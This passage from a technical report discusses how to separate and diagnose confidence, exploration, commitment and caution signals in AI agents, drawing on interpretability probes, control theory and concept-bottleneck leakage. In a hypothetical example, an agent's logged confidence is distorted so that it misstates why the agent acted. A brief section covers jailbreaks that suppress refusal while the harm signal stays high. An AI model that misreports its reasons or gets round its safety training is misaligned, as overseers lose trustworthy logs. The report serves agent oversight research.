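Similar activity did not mean that the agent was right, though. Average similarity was 0.903 for the 62 questions that Llama nearly always answered correctly and 0.932 for 21 questions where it was nearly always wrong but kept giving much the same answer. The difference was not statistically significant.

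Probes also failed to predict which runs were right. Mehta and Datta measured them by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen correct run higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the probes' AUROCs were between 0.34 and 0.56. The test was difficult because the ten runs were either all right or all wrong for 87 of the 100 questions, which left little variation to learn from.

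An overseer may not need internal activity to tell that an agent has settled. The similarity of the text that the runs retrieved predicted their consistency better than internal activity did (correlation −0.63), and internal activity added almost nothing once the researchers accounted for that text. Internal activity also had almost no correlation with consistency on hard questions (−0.02), compared with −0.57 on easy ones. A monitor that compared three unfinished runs predicted which questions would produce inconsistent runs, with an average AUROC of 0.81.

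Mehta and Datta also tried to make the agent settle by telling it, at step 3, to commit to a reasoning strategy. For comparison, they sometimes gave it filler text of the same length instead.

| Condition | Variation in run length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Filler text | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Told to commit | 0.095 | 90.8% |

The instruction reduced variation by 28% compared with the filler, but the difference from the standard agent was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The instruction did not improve accuracy.

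This measure would be of limited use in explaining why the disk-cleaning agent deleted a folder. It requires several runs of the same task, and similar runs could all be heading for the same mistake. It also doesn't measure commitment to a plan, because the experiment didn't test how the agent responds to contrary evidence. To call settling premature, an engineer would have to show that the agent ignored evidence that should have changed its course.

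### Judging a request and refusing it

Safety research offers a clearer example of two internal signals that affect the same decision. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* whether a model's judgement that a request is harmful differs from its tendency to refuse.

Zhao and colleagues compared the activity of Llama and Qwen models at the last token of the user's request with their activity at the last token of the whole input, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn. Harmful requests grouped together at the end of the request, whether or not the model later refused them, but by the end of the input, requests grouped by whether the model refused.

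Steering along either the harmfulness or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests. The refusal rate therefore couldn't distinguish the two directions, so the researchers appended a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No".

| Direction | Refusal of harmless requests | Answer to the question about harm |
|---|---|---|
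| Harmfulness | Rises | Changes from "No" to "Certainly" |
| Refusal | Rises | Usually stays "No" |

The same method separated overconfidence from low caution earlier. Here, the refusal rate replaces the deletion rate, and the question about harm replaces the calibration gap. The two rows of results differ, so the directions are not interchangeable.

It is less clear how to interpret the refusal direction. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* pointed out that a model that truly refused would decline to answer the question instead of answering "No". The researchers replied that the direction may mostly make the model produce words associated with refusal. If "No" is one of those words, that answer would not prove that the model still judged the request harmless.

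Even with this uncertainty, the two signals are useful for diagnosis. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. The model complied even though it represented the request as harmful, so training it to recognise harmful requests would be the wrong repair. Zhao and colleagues also used the harmfulness signal to detect jailbreaks that rely on persuasion. In a Qwen2 model, it detected 75% of them, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model built to detect unsafe prompts.

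Harmfulness and refusal roughly resemble an estimate and a decision, but they are not the same as confidence and caution. A model can be very confident that a request is harmful, or unsure whether it is. Some designers also prefer to link the harmfulness and refusal signals. *HARC* (2026) describes training that couples them to make models more resistant to jailbreaks.

### Signals for exploration

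Models also seem to have internal signals related to exploration. In *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) asked five small models to name as many animals as they could. Like people, the models listed related animals, such as sea animals, before switching to another group. Leckie and colleagues treated staying in a group as exploiting and switching as exploring.

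For four of the models, the researchers used a tool that estimates which words a layer's activity makes the model more likely to say. They counted how many of the 25 most active words were animals from the current group that the model had not yet named. As this count fell, the model became more likely to switch groups. Words related to the next group, such as "water", became more active before the switch. The researchers also found general directions that predicted switching, and steering along them made switches more or less frequent.

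These signals are for choosing what to say next, not for deciding whether to check a backup server. They are also tied to confidence in normal operation, because the models gave the next word a lower probability when they switched. An engineer who saw more switching in a log therefore could not tell whether the model put more weight on exploring or was less sure what to say.

Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024), in *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, used a task closer to the exploration that agents need. Mixtral-8x7B repeatedly chose between two buttons with noisy rewards and had to maximise its score. Even when both buttons gave 100 points on average, it usually settled on one after a few tries. Raising the sampling temperature hardly helped, and at high enough temperatures the model's output no longer contained a valid choice.

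The researchers then built a steering vector from records of the agent's activity:

v = (1/Z) Σ H · (x − x̄).

Here x is the activity just before a choice, x̄ is its average over the run, H is the entropy of the agent's choice between the buttons, and Z sets the scale. v therefore gives the most weight to activity from moments when the choice was most uncertain. Adding v made the agent try both buttons more evenly, and it also expressed more uncertainty in the reasoning it wrote before each choice.

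This side effect may be welcome if the goal is just to make an agent explore more, but it is a problem for diagnosis because the vector changes both expressed confidence and exploration. Rahn and colleagues' method of building the vector makes this likely, because entropy mixes confidence with exploration, as it does in reinforcement learning.

The result doesn't prove that Mixtral has only one signal for confidence and exploration. The vector may have lowered confidence, which in turn increased exploration. Researchers could test this by looking for a second vector that increases exploration without changing the agent's estimates of the two buttons.

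### Uncertainty from ignorance and from noise

An agent that is only 50% sure of something may need more information, or may be facing an outcome that no available check can settle. To explore sensibly, it needs to tell these cases apart. A common method runs several versions of a model, or the same model several times with internal randomness, and splits the entropy of their average prediction:

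total uncertainty = average entropy of each version + disagreement between versions.

The first term estimates uncertainty from noise, and the second estimates uncertainty from ignorance. If two versions both put the chance of a backup at 50%, the total is 0.69, all of it from noise. If one puts the chance at 99% and the other at 1%, the total is still 0.69, but the second term accounts for 0.64 because the versions disagree.

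The two estimates can still move together. In the calculation below, the versions always differ by the same amount in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that a backup exists.

| Chance of a backup, according to the two versions | Noise estimate | Ignorance estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 27% and 73% | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| 73% and 95% | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| 95% and 99% | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Both estimates fall as the probabilities approach 100%. If most of an agent's cases were like this, the two estimates would be strongly correlated, and an engineer would struggle to tell which one had led the agent to check.

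*Agentic Control in Variational Language Models* (Ruffenach, 2026) builds randomness into the hidden layers of a small language model so that the model can estimate noise and ignorance. A separate controller uses the model's uncertainty to choose between predicting directly, running more passes, fetching support and abstaining. The model predicted text better than a matched version without the randomness, and the controller used several of its actions. Ruffenach did not test how strongly the noise and ignorance estimates correlate, so the experiment doesn't show that they can support separate diagnoses.

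### Failures don't lie along one direction

Agent failures could be easy to monitor if they all shifted a network's activity in the same direction. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found little sign of this. They recorded an agent's activity before each step of simulated customer-service work, and used successful runs to calculate the normal average and spread of each number. They then scored each step by its distance from normal,

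z = √(average of ((x − μ)/σ)²),

where μ is the normal average of each number in x and σ is its normal spread. A run's score was that of its most unusual step.

This score separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.787 on 660 runs. The AUROC was 0.716 for counting the steps in a run and 0.551 for comparing the text with that of successful runs.

Naagarajan and Streif compared the full distance with the position along a single direction. The full distance did better on four of five datasets, all except a set of mathematics problems solved by a Qwen model. However, the single direction was the one along which successful runs varied most, and a direction trained to detect failures might have done better.

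They therefore also broke the activity down into thousands of simpler features and looked for one that was active mainly in failed runs.

| Task and model | Best single feature | Full distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen-7B | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics, Mistral-24B | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Customer service, Llama-8B | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Financial questions, Llama-8B | 0.65 | 0.75 |

This is good evidence against a single "failure" signal, but much weaker evidence about whether control signals are separate. If overconfidence, low caution and excessive commitment each had their own direction, failures as a group would still be spread over several directions. To test whether the signals are separate, researchers would need failures labelled by cause, but these runs were labelled only as successes or failures.

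An overseer could use the full distance to decide which runs to inspect, but not what to repair, because it reduces every kind of abnormality to one number. A monitor based on it would also raise many false alarms. If 5% of runs failed and the monitor flagged 10% of the successful ones, only about a quarter of the runs it flagged would be failures.

### Reading control signals from a frozen model

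*Multi-Head Latent Control* (Ghasemabadi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a compromise between designing separate signals into an agent and searching for them after training. It leaves the language model unchanged and trains two small networks, called heads, to read the model's internal activity.

The Capability Head estimates whether the model can handle the task. If the score is below a threshold, usually 0.8, a stronger model takes over. Otherwise, the Resolution Head scores three actions: asking the user for information, using a tool and declining. If the highest score is above 0.5, the system takes that action. If not, the model proceeds.

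Suppose the disk-cleaning agent has a capability score of 0.85 and scores of 0.30 for asking, 0.45 for using a tool and 0.10 for declining. The agent keeps control and deletes the folder without checking the backup server. If the second threshold were 0.4, the agent would use a tool first. The log contains all four scores and both thresholds, so an engineer can see why the system let the agent proceed and can work out what other settings would have done.

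The heads found information that the models were not using well. Ghasemabadi and colleagues tested the Resolution Head on choosing whether to answer, use a tool, ask for information or decline. Qwen3-VL-2B chose correctly 52.7% of the time by itself and 65.1% with the head. When the researchers simply told a small model to hand over tasks it was unsure about, it rarely did so.

In a trivia test, Qwen3-VL-4B searched the web 67 times and scored 0.292 when it decided when to search. When the Capability Head made the decision, the system searched 518 times and scored 0.756. Much of this gain comes from searching more often, and an agent that searched for every question might have scored higher. The result shows that the model searched far too little, but not how much of the improvement came from choosing the right questions to search for.

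On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a simulated phone, Qwen3-VL-4B succeeded in 47% of tasks and the larger Qwen3-VL-32B in 58%. Using the Capability Head to choose between them at each step raised success to 60% and cut the cost of the larger model by 90.7%, compared with using the larger model throughout.

The Capability Head worked best when it read the model's final layer, and the Resolution Head when it read a middle layer. This suggests that the information for the two decisions is not all in the same layer, but it doesn't show that the signals are independent, because the researchers did not steer one signal and check whether the other stayed the same.

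The heads also don't cover the four control parameters evenly. The capability score resembles confidence, but it concerns the whole task rather than a single belief, such as the belief that a backup exists. The Resolution Head combines exploration and caution, because using a tool, asking the user and declining all delay or prevent a risky act. Neither head measures commitment to a plan.

Ghasemabadi and colleagues tested whether the heads improve decisions, not whether they help people find faults. An engineer can check the thresholds easily, but each score comes from a trained network that could be wrong. A low capability score could mean that the model lacks a fact, has misunderstood the task or can't do the reasoning. Training the model further could also distort the signals, so the engineer would have to check the heads again after every update.

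## What does separation cost in performance?

An agent whose parts each do one job may be easier to diagnose, but an agent that optimises everything together might perform better. Control theorists have worked out exactly when joint optimisation performs better for some simple systems. For large learning agents, the evidence comes from benchmarks and is mixed.

### When estimating and acting are separate jobs

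Suppose a controller has to keep a room at a target temperature. Let x be how many degrees the room is above the target, and let u be the setting of a unit that can heat or cool. The next temperature is

x′ = ax + bu + noise,

and the controller sees only a thermometer reading, x + noise. It knows a and b. All the noise is Gaussian, and the controller tries to minimise the sum of x² and u² over time, each with a fixed weight.

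The best controller for this system has two parts. A Kalman filter, the standard estimator for such systems, turns the readings into a best guess x̂ and a variance that measures its uncertainty. A control rule then sets u = −Lx̂, where L depends on a, b and the cost weights but not on the noise. The noise does affect how much the filter adjusts its guess after each new reading, but the cost weights don't. Engineers can therefore design the two parts separately and do as well as any joint design, a result called the separation principle.

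The best control rule is the same as if the estimate x̂ were exactly right, which control theorists call certainty equivalence. The controller should act the same way whether the estimate's error variance is 0.1 or 10, so it does not need to be cautious or to explore.

This works because the controller's actions don't affect its uncertainty. Its inputs are known, so the filter can subtract their effect, and the remaining error is the same whatever the inputs were. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011) relies on this fact, and points out that a popular textbook proved the principle only for linear control rules but claimed it held "without qualification".

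A fault in such a controller is easy to trace. If the estimates are poor, the engineer repairs the filter without changing L. But the disk-cleaning agent doesn't fit this model, because it makes a yes-or-no choice in which one mistake does far more harm than the other, and because checking the backup server changes its uncertainty.

### Caution and probing in one example

In the early 1960s the control theorist Feldbaum observed that a controller may have to steer a system while also probing it to learn how it works. An action's dual effect is its effect on what the agent will know later.

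*State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) gives a small example. A controller's estimate of the state x has a variance of 2 before the next reading. The sensor's noise variance is 1 + x², so readings get worse as the state moves away from zero. If the controller keeps the state near 0, the reading cuts the estimate's variance to 0.67. If it moves the state to 2, the reading cuts the variance only to 1.43. Keeping the state near 0 therefore yields about three times as much information. With constant noise, both actions would yield the same amount.

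Klenske and Hennig use an even simpler system to show how the dual effect makes caution and exploration conflict. The controller has an exact temperature reading but only an estimate of b, the effect of each unit of input. Suppose the room is 1 degree too warm, a = 1, the noise variance is 1, and inputs cost nothing. The estimate has a mean μ of 1 and a variance σ² of 4. There is a 31% chance that b is negative, in which case trying to cool the room would heat it.

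After an input u, the expected square of the next temperature is

(x + μu)² + σ²u² + 1,

and the remaining variance of b is

σ²/(1 + σ²u²).

The middle term of the first formula is the risk from not knowing b. A certainty-equivalent controller ignores this term and chooses u = −x/μ, while a cautious controller includes it and chooses u = −μx/(μ² + σ²).

| First input | Expected next squared temperature | Remaining variance of b | Expected total over two steps |
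|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (do nothing) | 2.00 | 4.00 | 4.60 |
| −1 (ignore uncertainty) | 5.00 | 0.80 | 6.97 |
| −0.2 (cautious) | 1.80 | 3.45 | 4.38 |
| −0.33 (best for two steps) | 1.88 | 2.79 | 4.28 |

Ignoring uncertainty performs much worse at the first step than doing nothing, but it lets the controller learn the most about b. The cautious rule performs best at the first step, but the controller learns almost nothing about b from it.

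The last column gives the sum of the expected squared temperatures after the two steps, assuming the controller chooses the best second input. By this measure, the best first input is larger than the cautious one, because the controller learns more about b from a larger input and can then choose a better second one. Control theorists call the extra input probing.

In the table, a controller that accounts for its uncertainty but doesn't plan to learn performs about 2% worse than the best one, while a controller that ignores its uncertainty performs 63% worse. Planning to learn would probably help more over a longer run, because the controller would have more time to use what it learned.

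### When a cautious controller stops acting

When uncertainty is high, the cautious rule can prevent the learning that would make it less cautious. If the variance of b is 100, the cautious input shrinks to −0.01 and the variance falls only to 99, so the next input will be almost as small. Control theorists call this the turn-off phenomenon.

A large enough error can break the deadlock. If the room drifts 10 degrees above the target, the input reaches −0.1, which halves the variance. But with a variance of 10,000, the same error produces an input so small that the variance falls by only 1%.

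An engineer who sees a controller doing almost nothing can't tell from its inputs whether it is very uncertain or very cautious. To see why, let k be a caution weight on the variance, so that the rule becomes

u = −μx/(μ² + kσ²).

The cautious controller above has k = 1. In the same room, a controller with k = 1 and σ² = 4 chooses −0.2, and so does one with k = 4 and σ² = 1. Only the product kσ² affects the choice, so an observer can't determine k and σ² separately unless the controller logs its variance.

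The two controllers need different repairs. Dividing the caution weight by four lowers the second controller's expected next squared temperature from 1.68 to 1.50. The same change makes the first controller's input −0.5 and raises its expected next squared temperature from 1.80 to 2.25, which is worse than doing nothing. The first controller needs more information about b.

Logging the belief also lets an engineer detect probing. An input of −0.33 could come from a controller that has a variance of 4 and is probing, or from one that has a variance of 2 and is merely cautious. If the log gives a mean of 1 and a variance of 4, an input of −1 shows that the controller didn't account for its uncertainty, −0.2 shows that it accounted for uncertainty but didn't probe, and −0.33 shows that it accounted for uncertainty and also probed to learn more.

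The best policy's control input therefore depends jointly on the estimate, the uncertainty and how long new knowledge will stay useful. A separate module cannot set the right amount of exploration without using all three, but the controller can still expose each one. This coupling makes diagnosis difficult mainly when the intermediate quantities are missing from the log.

Designers rarely have the best policy to compare with. As Klenske and Hennig explain, the expected cost has no closed form even for two steps, and exact solutions are intractable for most systems. One approximation adds an exploration bonus to a certainty-equivalent rule, which brings back a separate exploration parameter. Such bonuses can work well when a task restarts many times under the same conditions, but they do not model how an action will change the controller's later beliefs. This omission matters more in a single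 continuous run, where the controller may be unable to return to a known state.

### When the dual effect costs nothing

In 1974 Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse published a condition for when a controller can ignore the dual effect in linear systems with quadratic costs and any kind of sensor. They claimed that certainty equivalence is best for every choice of cost weights if and only if the variance of the estimate does not depend on past inputs.

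Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, found a mistake in one direction of the proof. Certainty equivalence is best when inputs don't affect the variance, but it can also be best when they do.

Bar-Shalom and Tse had argued, roughly, that if inputs affected later uncertainty, the cost of that uncertainty would be lowest at a particular input. Since the certainty-equivalent input changes with the weight on u² and the cost of uncertainty doesn't, they concluded that the certainty-equivalent input could not minimise that cost for every weight. Derpich and Yüksel noticed an exception when the best guess x̂ is zero. The certainty-equivalent input is then zero for every weight, so it can minimise the cost of uncertainty for all of them.

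In the counterexample, the controller starts with no information except that the state is zero on average. At the next step, it observes only whether the state is positive or negative. This observation is most informative when both signs are equally likely, which an input of zero ensures. If a = b = 1 and the noise variance is 1, the state's remaining variance averages 0.73 after an input of 0 and 1.41 after an input of 2. An input of zero is therefore best both for steering the state and for gaining information about it, so a separated design loses no performance even though the input affects what the controller observes.

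Derpich and Yüksel also show that certainty equivalence holds under a weaker condition, in which the choice of policy need only leave the estimation errors unaffected within some set of policies that includes the best one and the certainty-equivalent one. For example, a sensor might be exact while the state stays within a certain range and noisy outside it. If the best controller keeps the state in that range, separation does not reduce performance, even though another controller could make the readings worse by letting the state leave it.

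In October 2026, Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, restated the question in terms of future costs. Their controller observes

y = θu + noise,

where θ is an unknown number with mean m and variance P. A larger input always teaches the controller more about θ, so the 1974 condition fails. But learning affects the best input only if it changes the expected future cost, J(m, P).

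Suppose the future loss is J = m² + λP, where m is the mean, P is the variance and λ is the weight on remaining uncertainty. An observation that lowers the variance by η also shifts the mean randomly, which raises m² by η on average, so the expected future loss changes by (1 − λ)η. If λ = 1, the two effects cancel and learning has no value. With m = 1, P = 4 and an immediate loss of (u − m)² + P, the best input u is then 1, the same as the certainty-equivalent input. The best input rises to about 1.33 if λ = 2, and falls to about 0.12 if λ = 0.5, when learning is harmful.

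For smooth cost functions, learning has no value anywhere exactly when

∂J/∂P = ½ ∂²J/∂m²,

which physicists know as the heat equation. Under mild conditions, Wang and colleagues also split any such J into a part for which learning is neutral and a remainder that contains the whole incentive to explore. In the example the remainder is (λ − 1)P. A designer could log it as a direct reading of how much the controller gains from exploring, even though the controller chooses its input by minimising a single total. The result covers one unknown number and one decision at a time, so extending it to an agent with many unknowns would take further work.

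### What has to pass between the parts

A controller can do best by ignoring how its actions affect its future estimates (the dual effect), even when it has a reason to influence them. Rabi, Ramesh and Johansson (2014), in *Separated design of encoder and controller for networked linear quadratic optimal control*, studied a sensor that sends compressed readings to a controller over a limited channel. They found that a separated design is best if both the sensor and the controller can use everything they have received so far.

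This can fail when the designer restricts the controller, for instance by making it choose a sequence of inputs in advance. Such a controller resembles an agent that is strongly committed to its plan, so commitment can create a need to coordinate estimation and action that a more flexible agent wouldn't have.

Designers can also remove the dual effect. In *On the Dual Effect in State-Based Scheduling of Networked Control Systems*, Ramesh, Sandberg and colleagues studied a scheduler that decides when a sensor may send data. When they removed past inputs from the scheduler's criterion, certainty equivalence held again. This made the controller simpler but sacrificed some performance, because the scheduler was no longer the best possible.

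In a language-model agent with an explicit decision layer, the performance loss is likely to come from information that the named signals leave out. Huang (2026), in *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy*, shows that acting on a summary of the agent's history loses no performance in a single decision if and only if all histories with the same summary share a best action. Li and colleagues apply the same test to factual questions.

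Suppose the disk-cleaning agent passes only its confidence p to the decision layer, and p is 0.8 for 20% of folders. For 70% of those folders, the backup server is online and the agent should check it. For the other 30%, the server is down and the agent should leave the folder alone. If a wrong choice has a loss of 1, the best rule for these folders is always to check, and the average loss is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 per folder. Also passing whether the server is online removes this loss and keeps p readable.

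A designer can widen the channel, but only after noticing what is missing. This partly answers the narrow-channel objection in *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*.

### The case for learned control

The best-known argument against building human ideas into AI agents is Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use growing computing power eventually outperform others by a large margin. Researchers often build their own knowledge into agents, which helps at first, but progress then levels off. In computer vision, for example, researchers discarded early methods that searched for edges and simple shapes in favor of networks that learn their own features.

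Sutton also urged researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about the contents of minds. Dividing control into confidence, exploration, commitment and caution may be such a simplification. If so, a design based on them could beat today's learned agents but fall behind later.

But this argument is about performance, not diagnosis. It also allows some built-in structure, since *The Bitter Lesson* notes that successful vision networks kept convolution, a fixed way of applying the same calculation across an image. A threshold that a designer can read may be closer to this kind of light structure than to a detailed theory of how an agent should think.

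The scalar example shows how learned control could gain an advantage. An agent trained on many such rooms, with total cost over two steps as its only signal, could learn to choose −0.33 without anyone deriving a formula for probing. Murphy similarly observes that training across many tasks can teach recurrent networks to gather information. An agent trained this way would need to represent its uncertainty about b in some form, but its training would not make that representation easy to read.

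### Learning rules discovered by machine

Researchers have also replaced parts of the learning algorithm itself. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) asked whether a machine could find alternatives to basic concepts such as value functions, which estimate future reward. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind produced a much stronger system, DiscoRL.

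In DiscoRL, an agent makes predictions whose meaning nobody specifies in advance. A second network, the meta-network, uses these predictions and the agent's rewards to determine how the agent should change. Its outputs are random at first. The researchers run a large population of agents in different environments and repeatedly adjust the meta-network so that the agents it trains perform better.

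One version of the rule came from training on 57 Atari games and another from 103 environments. DiscoRL matched or outperformed the best existing methods on several challenging benchmarks, including in environments not used to discover it. Its performance also improved as the number and variety of training environments grew, as expected from Sutton's argument.

The system formed its own predictive signals. Some carried information about large upcoming rewards, and others about the policy's future entropy. These are related to control parameters but don't match the four in this report. An engineer would have to work out after training what each prediction meant.

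DiscoRL is strong evidence that machines can design better learning rules than people, but weaker evidence against separate control parameters. The discovered rule determines how an agent learns, and a designer could train an agent with it and still put an explicit threshold between the agent's estimate and its action.

Later work shows how much the results depend on the training environments. *GREMLIN* (2026) used DiscoRL's method with 16 randomly generated neural environments instead of human-designed games. The resulting rule beat an untrained version on all 26 test games, but DQN, an older hand-designed algorithm, scored higher on most of them. Most of these discoveries also used a single agent in a stable environment. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) treats as an open question how such rules perform alongside a teammate that is also learning.

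Machine discovery can produce readable algorithms. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) searched for learning rules written as ordinary program code. To encourage unfamiliar designs, they excluded several standard mechanisms, including the separate actor and critic. The best rules were competitive with four established algorithms. Because the rules were sensitive to their numerical settings, a language model then proposed a suitable range for each one. A person can find and change these settings, although the code may not make clear what they do.

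### Splits that improved results

Separation has sometimes improved performance. Agent57 learned better with separate networks for score and novelty. Sun's split agents succeeded more often than unsplit ones, but the split agents also had other advantages.

UBC Computer Science (2021) describes another example, from Jeff Clune and his co-authors. In some Atari games, an agent has to pass many deadly hazards before it reaches anything new. An agent that explores by acting at random will often die on the way, a problem the researchers call derailment. If each of 100 steps carries a 2.5% chance of a fatal random move, the agent survives the trip 8% of the time.

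The solution was to separate returning from exploring. The agent first sticks to a route back to a promising place it has already found, taking no random actions, and only then starts to explore. In effect, exploration is zero on the way there and high after arrival. A single exploration setting for the whole game would have to compromise between the two phases.

The researchers used software that could save and reload a game's state, so the agent could return to the same place any number of times. A disk-cleaning agent usually can't restore a folder it has deleted, but it could use the same split if it worked on a copy of the disk.

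The successful splits and DiscoRL are consistent, because splits help when the designer knows something useful about the task, such as that random moves are dangerous on a known route, and learned rules help when a machine can find better ideas from experience than the designer has. None of these experiments compared otherwise identical agents with and without readable settings for confidence, exploration, commitment and caution, so we can't tell from them how much performance would be lost by adding such settings.

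## How can a designer check that the parameters are separate and stay so?

A designer can test whether an agent's four parameters work separately, and whether anyone could use them to explain a failure, by breaking one on purpose. People who don't know which one was broken then try to name it.

### A test with known faults

The test has six steps.

1. Log all four quantities at every decision, along with the evidence the agent had. Record the confidence estimate before the caution threshold can influence it.
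2. Change one parameter at a time and record everything observable, such as the deletion rate, the number of checks, the response to warnings and the calibration gap. The results fill in the sensitivity matrix.
3. Inject one known fault into each run.
4. Give the logs to diagnosticians who don't know the faults, as in the blind test on human data, and ask them to name the fault in each run.
5. Do the same with an agent trained end to end.
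6. Repeat the test after every round of training.

The third step can make the test too easy. If the designer creates a caution fault by lowering T from 0.9 to 0.6, and the log prints T, anyone reading the log can see the cause. Some faults should therefore leave the printed settings unchanged. For example, the designer could train the confidence estimate on misleading folder names. The designer could also break the code that compares warnings with κ, so that the agent never reconsiders even though κ looks normal.

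The numbers in the following table are invented. They show what the result might look like with 50 runs per fault.

| Injected fault | Named confidence | Named exploration | Named commitment | Named caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 45 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Exploration | 2 | 42 | 5 | 1 |
| Commitment | 3 | 15 | 30 | 2 |
| Caution | 3 | 2 | 1 | 44 |

The diagnosticians name 161 of the 200 faults correctly (80.5%), compared with 25% by chance. But they recognise only 30 of the 50 commitment faults (60%) and mistake 15 for exploration faults. Of their 39 errors, 20 are mix-ups between these two parameters. When the diagnosticians answer "exploration", they are right only 69% of the time (42 of 61), so an engineer who trusted that answer would often repair the wrong part.

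Exploring too little and overcommitting to a plan can produce the same log, in which the agent makes a plan, doesn't look again and carries it out. The harness could distinguish the two faults by showing the agent a new observation, such as a failed-backup warning. An agent that explores too little will probably drop the plan, while an overcommitted one will carry on. Merging the two labels would raise the score to 90.5% without any new observation, but the two faults need different repairs.

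Chance is also too weak a comparison. If diagnosticians named 70% of the faults in an agent trained end to end, separation would have added about 10 percentage points rather than 55. A fair comparison with such an agent is hard because it has no threshold to lower. The designer has to retrain it to introduce a fault, for instance with a smaller penalty for lost files, and retraining may change several things at once. Showing a third group the separated agent's runs without its readings would show how much the readings contribute.

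With 200 runs each time, a drop of less than about 8 points in the total score between rounds of training could be due to chance. A drop in a single row would have to be larger before the designer could be sure that something had changed.

### Removing one component at a time

Removing a component is another way to learn what it controls. Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, did this with language-model agents that had components for reasons, memory, vetoes and a record of the agent's own state. For each event, the agent chose one of six actions, such as option A, option B, veto or defer. Jia changed a piece of information that should affect the choice, or changed only an irrelevant detail, and fixed the right answer in advance without showing it to the model. Each component's score was

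P(right action after a relevant change) − P(different action after an irrelevant change).

An agent that changed its action after every change, relevant or not, would score zero at best.

In all seven collections of test events, the full agent outscored the version without the reason component by at least 0.96 on responding to reasons, and the version without the veto component by at least 0.99 on responding to vetoes. These effects are very large, but a test of separation must also check that the veto score stays the same when the reason component is missing, and the criteria did not require this. For memory and the self-record, Jia compared the full agent with one that lacked all four components and chose more randomly, so the comparison can't show what either component does alone.

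The effect of removing a component also depends on how the tester removes it. Across four models with public weights, ordinary removals lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.041. In one of those models, removing the decisive information more completely lowered accuracy from 0.998 to 0.037. A large drop is expected there, since an agent can't respond to information it doesn't have. A weak effect, however, can mean either that the component does little or that the same information reaches the agent by another route. If switching off the disk-cleaning agent's confidence estimate hardly changes its deletions, the folder names may still be leading it to the same choices.

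### Named signals that carry other information

Researchers have closely studied one form of failed separation, called leakage, in concept bottleneck models. These models first predict named concepts from an input, such as whether a bird has black wings, and then use them to predict the answer, such as the species. Leakage occurs when a concept's predicted value carries information that doesn't belong to the concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that had to recognise men and encoded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

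Leakage arises because a predicted concept is usually a number between 0 and 1, which can carry more information than a yes or no. A model might give "black wings" a value of 0.05 for one species and 0.4 for another. Both values count as "no", so the concept looks accurate, but the last stage of the model can use the difference to tell the two species apart.

The disk-cleaning agent could develop the same fault. Suppose training penalises it for deleting folders that are in use, but p is the network's only input to the decision rule. With T = 0.9, the network can protect such a folder by outputting p = 0.85, even if a backup almost certainly exists. The agent then behaves well, but the reason recorded in its log is wrong. If an engineer corrected p to 0.98, the agent would delete a folder that is in use.

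In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models that looked almost identical on ordinary tests, then replaced every predicted concept with its true value. The last column shows how far accuracy fell below that of a final stage trained on true concepts.

| Data set and model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Shortfall with true concepts |
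|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, first model | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| TabularToy, second model | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30 points |
| dSprites, first model | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| dSprites, second model | 99.2% | 96.5% | 14 points |
| 3dshapes, first model | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 3dshapes, second model | 100% | 100% | 67 points |

To show that a signal means what its name suggests, a designer has to check that its readings are accurate and that the agent still works when the signal is overwritten with the true value.

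Parisini and colleagues also measure leakage directly, as

max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y)).

Here c is the true concept, ĉ is the predicted one and y is the right answer. I measures how much information one quantity contains about another, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer. The score is positive when the prediction contains more information about the answer than the true concept does. For the disk-cleaning agent, c would be whether a backup exists, ĉ would be p, and y would be whether deletion is right.

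Their training objective helps to explain how separation decays. It minimises

λ · (error on concepts) + (error on the task),

where λ is the weight on getting the concepts right. Leakage was worst when λ was small, and raising λ reduced it but never to zero. If a designer trains an agent's confidence estimate carefully and later trains the whole agent on outcomes alone, λ is in effect zero in the later round, and nothing holds p to its original meaning.

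There are other ways to test for leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures how far a model's accuracy exceeds the highest accuracy its true concepts would allow. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels among the training examples and retrains the model. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance. One design passed this test, while another leaked strongly.

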